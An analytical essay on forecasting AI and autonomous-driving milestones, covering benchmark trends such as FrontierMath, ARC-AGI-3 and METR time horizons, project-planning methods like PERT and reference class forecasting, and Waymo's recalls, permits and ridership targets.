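Forecasters badly underestimated the final rise. On May 9, 2026, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, gave a 4% chance that the score would reach 90% by the end of the year. They thought 60–70% was the most likely range. If GPT-6 Astra's result stands, the 4% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.92.

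The traders may have misjudged the test more than they misjudged AI. Two days later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. A trader who suspected this and didn't expect repairs could reasonably have thought scores would stall at around two-thirds. By June 16, after the repairs, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 98.9% chance of a score of at least 80%.

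Tier 4 scores therefore seem to follow a fast trend that accelerated somewhat, but the test will reach its maximum score too soon to track that trend for long. Mathematics still has many harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A forecaster who looked only at that test would conclude that AI had made very little progress in mathematics.

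### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments by interacting with them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, which is the model's score with a custom adapter. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

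This is the strongest candidate for a real jump among the recent tests, since scores went from almost nothing to well over half in about six months. But it's hard to tell from a score under 1% how close the models were to succeeding. A model that solves one environment in 10,000 and one that solves one in 150 both score under 1%, although the second is far ahead. With only that starting score, nobody can calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate the jump represents.

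The setup also mattered more than the newer model. Changing the setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 37 points, while two months of further development added fewer than eight on the standard setup. It is hard to say how much of the rise since March reflects better reasoning and how much better ways of connecting a model to the test.

Public forecasts for ARC-AGI-3 seem to be scarce, perhaps because the test was so new. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which drew 143 forecasters, covered the earlier ARC-AGI-2 instead.

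### Has driving had a jump?

The most plausible jump in driving software is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024. Earlier versions used a large amount of hand-written code to decide how the car should move. Version 12 replaced most of that code with an end-to-end neural network.

Nobody outside Tesla has the data to measure the improvement properly. Owners choose which takeovers to report, and these reports vary with the routes they drive and how cautious they are.

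On METR's rough trend, the distance Tesla's system drives between failures doubles every 20 months. A version that suddenly went four times as far would be about three years ahead of that trend, a jump comparable to AlexNet's. A ten-year discontinuity would require a version that went 64 times as far.

Version 12 probably did not bring a 64-fold improvement, because Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars, and its first robotaxis, more than a year later, still carried safety operators. A smaller jump, equal to a few years of progress, is quite possible. Musk's forecast of better-than-human driving by the end of 2023 would have required a much bigger jump than version 12 delivered.

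Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco jumped after 2022, but mileage measures how much a company uses its cars, not how well they drive. It leaves out all progress made while a safety driver is still in the car. Similarly, planes got faster for years before the first non-stop transatlantic flight, but their speed didn't count toward the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile's 1957 jump in that record by tracking rocket speeds before any rocket could cross an ocean. The equivalent for driving would be tracking failures per mile in supervised cars.

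### A base rate for forecasters

The trends that AI Impacts studied each had an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in the next ten years. Because the researchers looked for abrupt cases, the figure for an ordinary trend may well be lower. Few forecasts of self-driving or other learned capabilities should depend on a jump of that size.

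But AI Impacts' thresholds, which suit slow technologies, are a poor fit for fast ones. If a capability doubles every four months, a ten-year jump means 30 doublings at once, or about a billionfold improvement. On a 100-point test where scores rise by 50 points a year, no jump can be worth more than two years. The absence of ten-year jumps in software is therefore weak evidence that software progress is smooth. Even an eight-month jump can matter a great deal to someone planning for next year.

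Chess has the best record of smaller jumps because its ratings cover every year, not just the famous ones. They show one jump equal to four years of normal progress in 34 years, which suggests a chance of about 3% a year. If a steady trend puts a driving milestone ten years away, there is roughly a 26% chance of at least one such jump in that time, which could bring the milestone forward by up to four years. Otherwise the estimate stays at ten years, before allowing for delays.

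This estimate is fragile because it rests on one event in one game. The chess record is compatible with a rate of anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 15% a year. AlexNet, AlphaGo and o3 can't narrow that range, because people remember them for being surprising and nobody has counted the years in which nothing similar happened.

After a jump, a forecaster should also reconsider the future rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. There are also counterexamples, such as the Egyptian pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

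## What do the methods used for engineering programmes get right and wrong?

Large jumps are too rare to plan around, so a company that needs a launch date usually estimates it as a bridge builder would, by listing the work, estimating how long each piece will take and calculating when the last piece will be finished. These methods work fairly well for opening a robotaxi service in another city, but badly for teaching a car to drive, because nobody can list the mistakes the car has yet to make.

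### Adding up the tasks

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to open in a new city. Its planners divide the launch into tasks and note which ones have to wait for others. Independent tasks can go ahead at the same time, so the launch date depends on the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest, called the critical path.

For each task, planners estimate three durations: a if everything goes well, m as the most likely, and b if things go badly. The expected duration is (a + 4m + b)/6. The formula comes from PERT, a planning method that the US Navy and its contractors developed in the late 1950s for the Polaris missile. Here is an invented example, in months.

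| Task | Has to wait for | a | m | b | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the streets | Nothing | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Test the cars there | Mapping | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Build a depot with chargers | Nothing | 3 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| Train the depot's staff | Depot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Obtain a permit | Nothing | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

Mapping and testing take 6.5 months together, the depot and its staff take 8, and the permit takes 5. The launch should therefore take 8 months. The permit could come two months late without delaying the launch, but each week lost on the depot delays it by a week. A manager can use this to decide where to spend extra money.

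The chance of launching within eight months is still below 50%. PERT estimates the standard deviation of each task's duration, a measure of how much it might vary, as (b − a)/6. If the chains are independent and their durations roughly follow a bell curve, the depot chain has about a 50% chance of finishing in time, the mapping chain 83% and the permit 96%. The chance that all three finish in time is 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.96, or about 40%, so a schedule can be too early even when every estimate in it is fair.

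### The planning fallacy

People tend to expect their own project to go faster than similar projects have gone, even when they know how long those took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the "planning fallacy" in 1979.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students' estimates averaged 33.9 days realistically, 27.4 days if everything went as well as it could, and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their average worst-case estimate, and only about 30% finished by their own realistic date.

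The three-point formula would hardly have helped. It gives (27.4 + 4 × 33.9 + 48.6)/6 = 35.3 days, only 1.4 days more than the realistic estimate. The formula depends on a sensible pessimistic estimate, b, and the students' 48.6 days was still less than the time they normally took.

The same psychologists found in 1995 that students' stated confidence levels were no more reliable. When students named a date by which they were 99% sure they would finish an academic project, 45% finished by that date.

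Buehler and colleagues think people make this mistake because they plan by picturing the steps ahead and ignore how their earlier projects went. In another of their experiments, the bias largely disappeared when students first had to recall past assignments and connect them to the present one. Writing a thesis is very different from developing a robotaxi, but these students had no investors to persuade, so sincere optimism is apparently enough to produce dates that are far too early.

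### Learning from finished projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in large projects, turned this remedy into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of past projects that are similar enough to the new one to be informative and numerous enough to give meaningful statistics. She then compares each project's final cost or duration with its original estimate to see how overruns are distributed. Finally, she adds enough to the new project's estimate to give the chance she wants of staying within it.

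Flyvbjerg's team did this for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. A rail project needed 40% on top of its basic estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For roads, the additions were 15% and 32%.

Consultants first used these figures that year to check the budget of a tram line in Edinburgh. The basic estimate was £256 million, and adding 57% gave about £400 million. The tram opened in 2014, on a shortened route, and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. Adding 57% brought the estimate closer to the final cost, but even this cautious adjustment covered less than two-fifths of the overrun.

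Flyvbjerg has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects, which he and Dan Gardner describe in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). Only 8.5% of the projects met both their budget and their schedule, and results varied enormously by kind of project.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by at least 50% | Average overrun in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |
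| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Information technology (IT) | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |

IT, the category that includes software, has by far the longest tail of cost overruns. The worst 18% of projects add 0.18 × 447, or about 80 percentage points, to the average overrun. The overall average is only 73%, so the other 82% of projects must have come in about 9% under budget on average. An IT manager who adds 73% to her budget will therefore usually have far too much money and occasionally far too little. It is better to use the whole distribution to find the budget that has an 80% or 90% chance of being enough.

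Delays tend to be smaller than cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that one in six of 1,471 IT projects had a cost overrun averaging 200%, but those projects ran only about 70% late. A 2014 study co-written by Flyvbjerg found that 245 large dams took an average of 44% longer than planned.

### Why the methods fail for learned skills

A critical-path schedule requires a complete list of tasks and a way to tell when each task is finished. A company developing a learned skill can't make such a list, because it can't schedule repairs for mistakes it hasn't seen.

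A company can estimate how likely its self-driving cars are to fail in a new way. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into types, and 60 of those types have occurred only once. A rule devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new type at about 60/200, or 30%. A falling percentage would be encouraging, but the company still wouldn't know what the new failures will be or how long each will take to fix. The estimate also applies only while the cars keep driving in the same conditions. Adding freeways or a snowy city would bring new types of failure.

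Companies also struggle to tell when a repair is finished. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, describes 13 incidents in freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software, which it had installed by June 29 on every car capable of driverless operation.

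A project schedule would have shown the repair as 100% complete that day. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. Kelety reports that when California's regulator barred the company from the state's freeways, it called these "recurring incursions" an imminent hazard. On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes. The company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

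Something similar happened with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Every affected car already had the updated software when Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Federal investigators are now examining whether the update failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after it. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in February that a software release had addressed the problem but wasn't a total fix, because every situation with a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

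Bugs come back in ordinary programs too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a programmer can often write a test for the exact fault she repaired. A requirement like "handle school buses correctly" covers an unlimited number of situations, and a car that passes a thousand of them may still fail the next one.

Corrections for overruns can only make a date later, so they worsen a forecast that is already too late. The 2016 survey's date for AI producing publishable new theorems was 2066. Lengthening that wait by the dams' 44% overrun would have moved the date to 2088, but AI did this by 2026. Longer waits would also have worsened the survey's score on the narrower tasks that Levermore graded.

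A reference class could also move a date earlier, for example one made up of past forecasts of AI test scores, many of which AI beat. But the errors in those forecasts depended heavily on who made them and when, as the 2016 and 2022 surveys showed, so they are a much less stable guide than railway overruns.

### Would a reference class have improved the early self-driving forecasts?

It almost certainly would have for the dates that companies announced. Flyvbjerg's figures for IT projects and dams were published by 2014, before most of those announcements. The next table increases the time each forecaster expected to need by 44%, the average delay for dams, and by 70%, the delay for the worst IT projects.

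| Forecast | Original date | With 44% added | With 70% added | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sept 2012: the public can experience the cars | Sept 2017 | Late 2019 | Early 2021 | Public driverless rides in 2020 |
| Ford, Aug 2016: high-volume robotaxis | End of 2021 | Spring 2024 | Autumn 2025 | Never launched |
| GM, Nov 2017: robotaxis in several dense cities | End of 2019 | Late 2020 | Mid-2021 | Never launched |
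| Musk, Nov 2018: full self-driving | End of 2019 | Mid-2020 | Late 2020 | Customers must still supervise |

The correction would have cut Google's error from about three years to at most about one. The other dates would still have been wrong, but by less, and a city council that planned around the corrected dates would have wasted less effort.

Extending a forecast by a percentage does very little when the forecaster always says "next year". Even with 70% more time, Musk would have missed all 12 of his deadlines that have passed, because 70% of a few months is still only months. The best reference class for Musk was his own earlier forecasts about autonomy. By 2019 they were enough to show that a short deadline from him didn't mean the event was close.

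The Ford and GM rows show another problem with overrun data, which cover only finished projects and so can't be used to estimate the chance that a company gives up. A forecaster in 2016 needed to estimate both the delay and the chance of cancellation, and Flyvbjerg's averages supplied only an estimate of the delay.

She also had to choose a class before any driverless service had been finished. Litman chose earlier car technologies, such as automatic transmissions, and was much too pessimistic about taxis. The same correction would have made a more cautious forecast less accurate. Underwood's panel said in 2014 that robotic taxis would arrive in 2030. Adding 44% to that 16-year wait moves the date to 2037, 17 years after Waymo opened its first driverless taxis to the public.

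Overrun corrections work best on dates from people who are selling or building the product. An outside expert may already have allowed for delay, and correcting that expert's date would then count the delay twice.

### Opening another city

Once Waymo's cars could drive without anyone on board, much of the remaining work began to look like ordinary engineering. Each new city needs maps, depots, chargers, cars and permits, and Waymo has opened enough cities to know roughly how long these take. A manager can check whether a depot has power, and a charger that works will usually keep working.

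Claims Journal reports that Waymo can go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. When Waymo opened in Orlando in February 2026, the mayor said the city had been working with the company for "several months" (Waymo (2026)). The last stage, from driverless rides for employees to rides for the public, can be short. In early July, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that employee rides would soon begin in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Less than two months later, some members of the public could ride in the three cities other than Las Vegas, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14 cities. Las Vegas opened soon afterwards.

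Waymo's forecasts for individual cities have been fairly accurate. In February it expected to start service during 2026 in Nashville, Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver, according to Claims Journal. By early December it was carrying passengers in four of those six cities, and in Tampa, which wasn't on the list. San Diego is a useful test because Waymo gave a narrower date. It promised the first riders there in "mid-2026", according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, and they came at the start of September, about two months late.

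California's permits show how a reference class with only a few cases works. The Department of Motor Vehicles first decides where the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission must then approve the company's plan for keeping passengers safe. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) gives the dates of all four of Waymo's requests to the commission.

| What Waymo asked for | Filed | Approved | Days |
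|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in and around San Francisco | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Jan 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of the state, including San Diego, and a new vehicle | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 |

The first request needed a vote by the commissioners, but staff could approve the later ones, so a forecaster in January 2026 would sensibly have left out the first and used the other two, which averaged 48 days. The forecast would have been mid-March, but the approval came five months later. The average of all three earlier cases, 112 days, was also too short.

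The fourth request differed in partly foreseeable ways. It covered far more territory and a new vehicle, and San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the cars that had blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut. Huneycutt dismissed the objection as outside the scope of the review, but in May the commission's staff asked Waymo for more information, including how it protects riders during major disruptions. A failure in one city therefore probably lengthened the wait in another, and a schedule that treats the software and the permit as separate tasks would miss that effect.

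The permit may not have determined when San Diego opened, though. Waymo didn't need California's approval to open in Denver or Tampa, yet it announced the first public riders there on the same day as in San Diego. The company may have been waiting for cars or staff in all three cities, or it may have preferred a single announcement.

### The target of a million rides a week

Mawakana set a more ambitious target for the whole service, saying it should provide a million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Waymo repeated in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth*, in December 2025, that it was on a path to this figure.

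Rides are easy to count, and Waymo has announced the number from time to time. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) gives 50,000 paid rides a week for May 2024 and 500,000 for March 2026. Waymo also reported 100,000 in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. The doubling time is the number of months × ln 2 / ln(growth factor). From August 2024 to April 2025, rides grew 2.5-fold in eight months, so the doubling time was 8 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about six months.

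| Period | Weekly rides | Months | Doubling time | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to Aug 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| Aug 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 8 | 6 months | 19,000 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 | 11 months | 23,000 |

Each doubling time was about twice as long as the one before. To reach a million weekly rides by the end of December, Waymo had to double again in nine months, so its growth had to speed up after slowing for two years. If the next doubling also took 11 months, Waymo would reach a million in February 2027. If it kept adding 23,000 weekly rides each month, it would have about 700,000 at the end of 2026 and reach a million in January 2028.

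The target looked more reasonable from the annual figures. Waymo reported giving more than three times as many rides in 2025 as in 2024. Claims Journal put the service at about 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, and growth at a rate of tripling each year would have taken it just past a million by the end of December. But the slowdown was visible earlier in the weekly figures than in the annual totals, because a year that starts low and ends high will comfortably beat the previous year's total even if growth has already weakened.

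Waymo will almost certainly miss the target. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, from November, still gives "over 500,000" paid trips a week, and reports from early December repeat it. Since 500,000 is a minimum, ridership could have grown somewhat. The monthly figures that companies must give to California are better evidence. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates about 357,000 rides a week there in September, only 8% above the previous peak in April.

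California's April peak was about 330,000 rides a week, so the rest of the country had very roughly 170,000 a week in the spring. If California has stayed at its September level, the rest of the country would now need about 643,000 for the total to reach a million, nearly four times as many as in the spring. New cities open with few cars and a waiting list, so growth on that scale is very unlikely.

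### Are there enough cars?

By October, Waymo was giving half a million rides a week with about 4,000 cars, or 125 rides per car. At that rate, a million weekly rides would take 8,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) reports that Waymo wanted that many by the end of 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 cars and will pay for the expansion partly with $5 billion of new debt.

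Recall filings can be used to check these plans. In early July, Waymo recalled its 3,871 freeway-capable driverless cars. The November recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The July figure left out any cars that couldn't use freeways, so the fleet grew by at most about 617 in four and a half months, or 135 a month. Reaching 8,000 by December 31 would take about 3,500 more cars in six weeks. Reaching 20,000 by the end of 2027 would take more than 1,100 a month, at least eight times the recent pace.

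The 2026 figure is therefore out of reach, but the 2027 one is harder to judge. Factories can increase output quickly once a production line works, and Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo. But AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* counted only about 300 of Waymo's new Ojai vans in commercial service. Flyvbjerg's method suits this forecast because many carmakers have increased production of a new model and their delays are on record. Forecasters should start from those delays before considering Waymo's own plans.

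More cars wouldn't guarantee more rides. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The cars had no passenger for nearly 48% of those miles, up from 41%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or that the loss of the freeways may have left its cars poorly distributed. If demand is the limit, 8,000 cars would have given fewer than a million rides.

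### What the freeway ban does to the schedule

Waymo had wanted to offer freeway rides since Google started the project in 2009, and launched them 16 years later, in November 2025. Shortly before the launch, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The service ran for about six months before its first pause.

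That pause seems to have noticeably reduced Waymo's ridership. California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13% below April's peak, and then rose 24% in September after the freeways reopened. Other causes, such as summer holidays, may have contributed. A similar drop from the November ban would delay the million-ride week by several months at the recent rate of growth.

The first pause is the only precedent for how long the second might last. Waymo stopped driving on freeways on May 19 and, according to NHTSA, began to return on June 25, 37 days later. Hubbard says that access came back gradually and dates the return to the end of July, more than two months after the pause began. NHTSA's date is probably when the first cars returned, and Hubbard's is probably when ordinary riders noticed. Counting from November 11, with the same delays, the first cars would return around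 December 18 and ordinary service would resume in the second half of January 2027.

Both dates are probably too early for California. Waymo now has to convince a regulator that has already seen one repair fail, whereas in the summer it decided for itself when its repair was good enough. Waymo's last request to California's other regulator took about four times as long as the two before it. The company could resume freeway rides sooner in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where it chose to stop them.

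## When can a measured trend be extended to a date?

Even when nobody can list the remaining work, a forecaster can calculate a date if she knows how good a system is, how good it has to be and how fast it is improving. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules of this kind. The method works best when the trend is extended only a short way, using a measure that is closely tied to the milestone and keeps its meaning as the system improves. Forecasts of AI's software skills only partly meet these conditions, and forecasts based on public data about Tesla's cars barely meet them.

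### From a growth rate to a date

The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick a measure tied to the milestone. Serious failures per mile bear directly on whether a company can remove the safety driver, but the size of its fleet doesn't.
2. Check that the measure keeps its meaning. A doubling should represent a similar amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and the test should stay the same.
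3. Fit a growth curve. If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, its base-2 logarithm rises in a straight line, and the slope is the number of doublings per year.
4. Set the threshold before calculating the date, so that a convenient date can't influence the choice.
5. Carry the uncertainty in every input through to a range of dates.

If a quantity doubles every D years, then after t years it has grown to its current level × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the target and solving for t gives the central formula:

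years = doubling time × log2(target / current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. For example, if a car drives 1,000 miles between failures, needs to reach 32,000 miles, and doubles its distance every year, it needs five doublings, which take five years.

The accuracy of a long extrapolation depends mostly on getting the growth rate right. For example, a forecast might assume that a self-driving car travels 1,000 miles between failures and that this distance doubles every year. If the car already travels 2,000 miles between failures, it will reach the target one year earlier than forecast, however distant the target is. But if the doubling time is really 1.2 years, the forecast is one year too early for a target five doublings away and two years too early for one ten doublings away.

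### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for such forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

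p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives h × (1/4)^(1/β) as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.87 in this version of the formula. A model with a one-hour time horizon would then succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

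A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an AI's chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, which differs from how long an AI can work alone because AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

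The method makes sense only where longer tasks are harder. METR found that this was barely true for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which has little practical meaning.

### From seven months to 3.6

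METR has published several doubling times, and they don't all cover the same years or tasks.

| Published | Models and tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019, original tasks | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Models since 2019, mostly on revised tasks | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days (2.9 months) |
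| November 2026 | Largely software tasks, with new, harder ones | About 3.6 months |

In the January revision, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made growth look faster, although the models hadn't changed.

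In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by making their curves too shallow. The correction lowered those estimates by up to 20%.

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It is about half the original estimate but longer than January's estimate for models since 2024, so the published figures don't show a steady acceleration. A rough check gives a similar rate. The leading model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, though the two results come from different tasks.

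### A worked forecast for month-long tasks

Suppose we want to know when AI will complete half of all software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 would take log2(167/27) = 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would get there in 9.5 months, in September 2027.

The current level is uncertain, though. METR says its confidence intervals often range from about half to twice the estimate. The table shows how the date changes with the current level and the doubling time.

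| True time horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 27 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 13.5 hours | December 2027 | January 2029 |

The corners of the table are less likely than the middle. A forecaster can account for this by drawing a doubling time and a current level at random from their plausible ranges, calculating the date, and repeating this thousands of times. If there is an 80% chance that the doubling time is between 3.6 and 7 months, and a 95% chance that the current level is within a factor of two of 27 hours, the median date is about the end of 2027, with an 80% range from roughly August 2027 to July 2028.

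That range still assumes the trend continues. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential before it starts to flatten, so past data can't rule out a later slowdown. A jump in capability could instead bring the date forward, though large jumps are rare.

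In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recalls her January forecast of 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026. The low end corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months, and the high end to about four months.

### What critics dispute

The critics mostly question what the time horizon means and how accurately METR can measure it. The growth rate has held up better. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would move a forecast by a little over four months.

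If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could also bias the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of a task's length. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve was also better than METR's approach at predicting results they had held back.

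This weakens forecasts based on the years when models crossed the flat region. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so the first three doublings after it were probably unusually easy. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

The most common objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that all of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR's human testers are a small and biased sample. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' scores were moving through in 2025. The subject of each task was public, so a lab could have improved its score by practising on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally.

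METR has acknowledged many of these limits. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the measure's main creators wrote that people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

Evidence from inside AI companies strengthens this objection. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam derived the benchmark-based estimates from a general index of AI ability rather than from direct METR measurements, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. But he argues that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem for forecasters than a constant gap.

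OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rapid improvement on its researchers' own tasks between March and October. Naam's claim and OpenAI's can both be true. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. I calculated the last two roughly by fitting METR's formula to those figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
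| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By these numbers, AI quickly got better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slowly became reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the measured range, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work in October. On METR's own tasks, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

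A forecast of reliable work depends heavily on which trend is extended. Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour day at 80% success requires about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's rate and nearly eight years at the slower one. Someone forecasting when OpenAI can hand a day's research to an agent without checking every step should therefore give more weight to the company's own tasks, even though the data cover only a few months.

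### Extending Tesla's trend

Driving has no standard set of timed tasks, so METR used a different method for Tesla's system in its July 2025 comparison. It took the average distance between disengagements from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few miles and weighted city and highway miles equally. It then converted miles into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

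For example, suppose a version averages 120 miles between disengagements, 60 in cities and 60 on highways. The city miles take two hours and the highway miles take one, so it averages three hours between disengagements.

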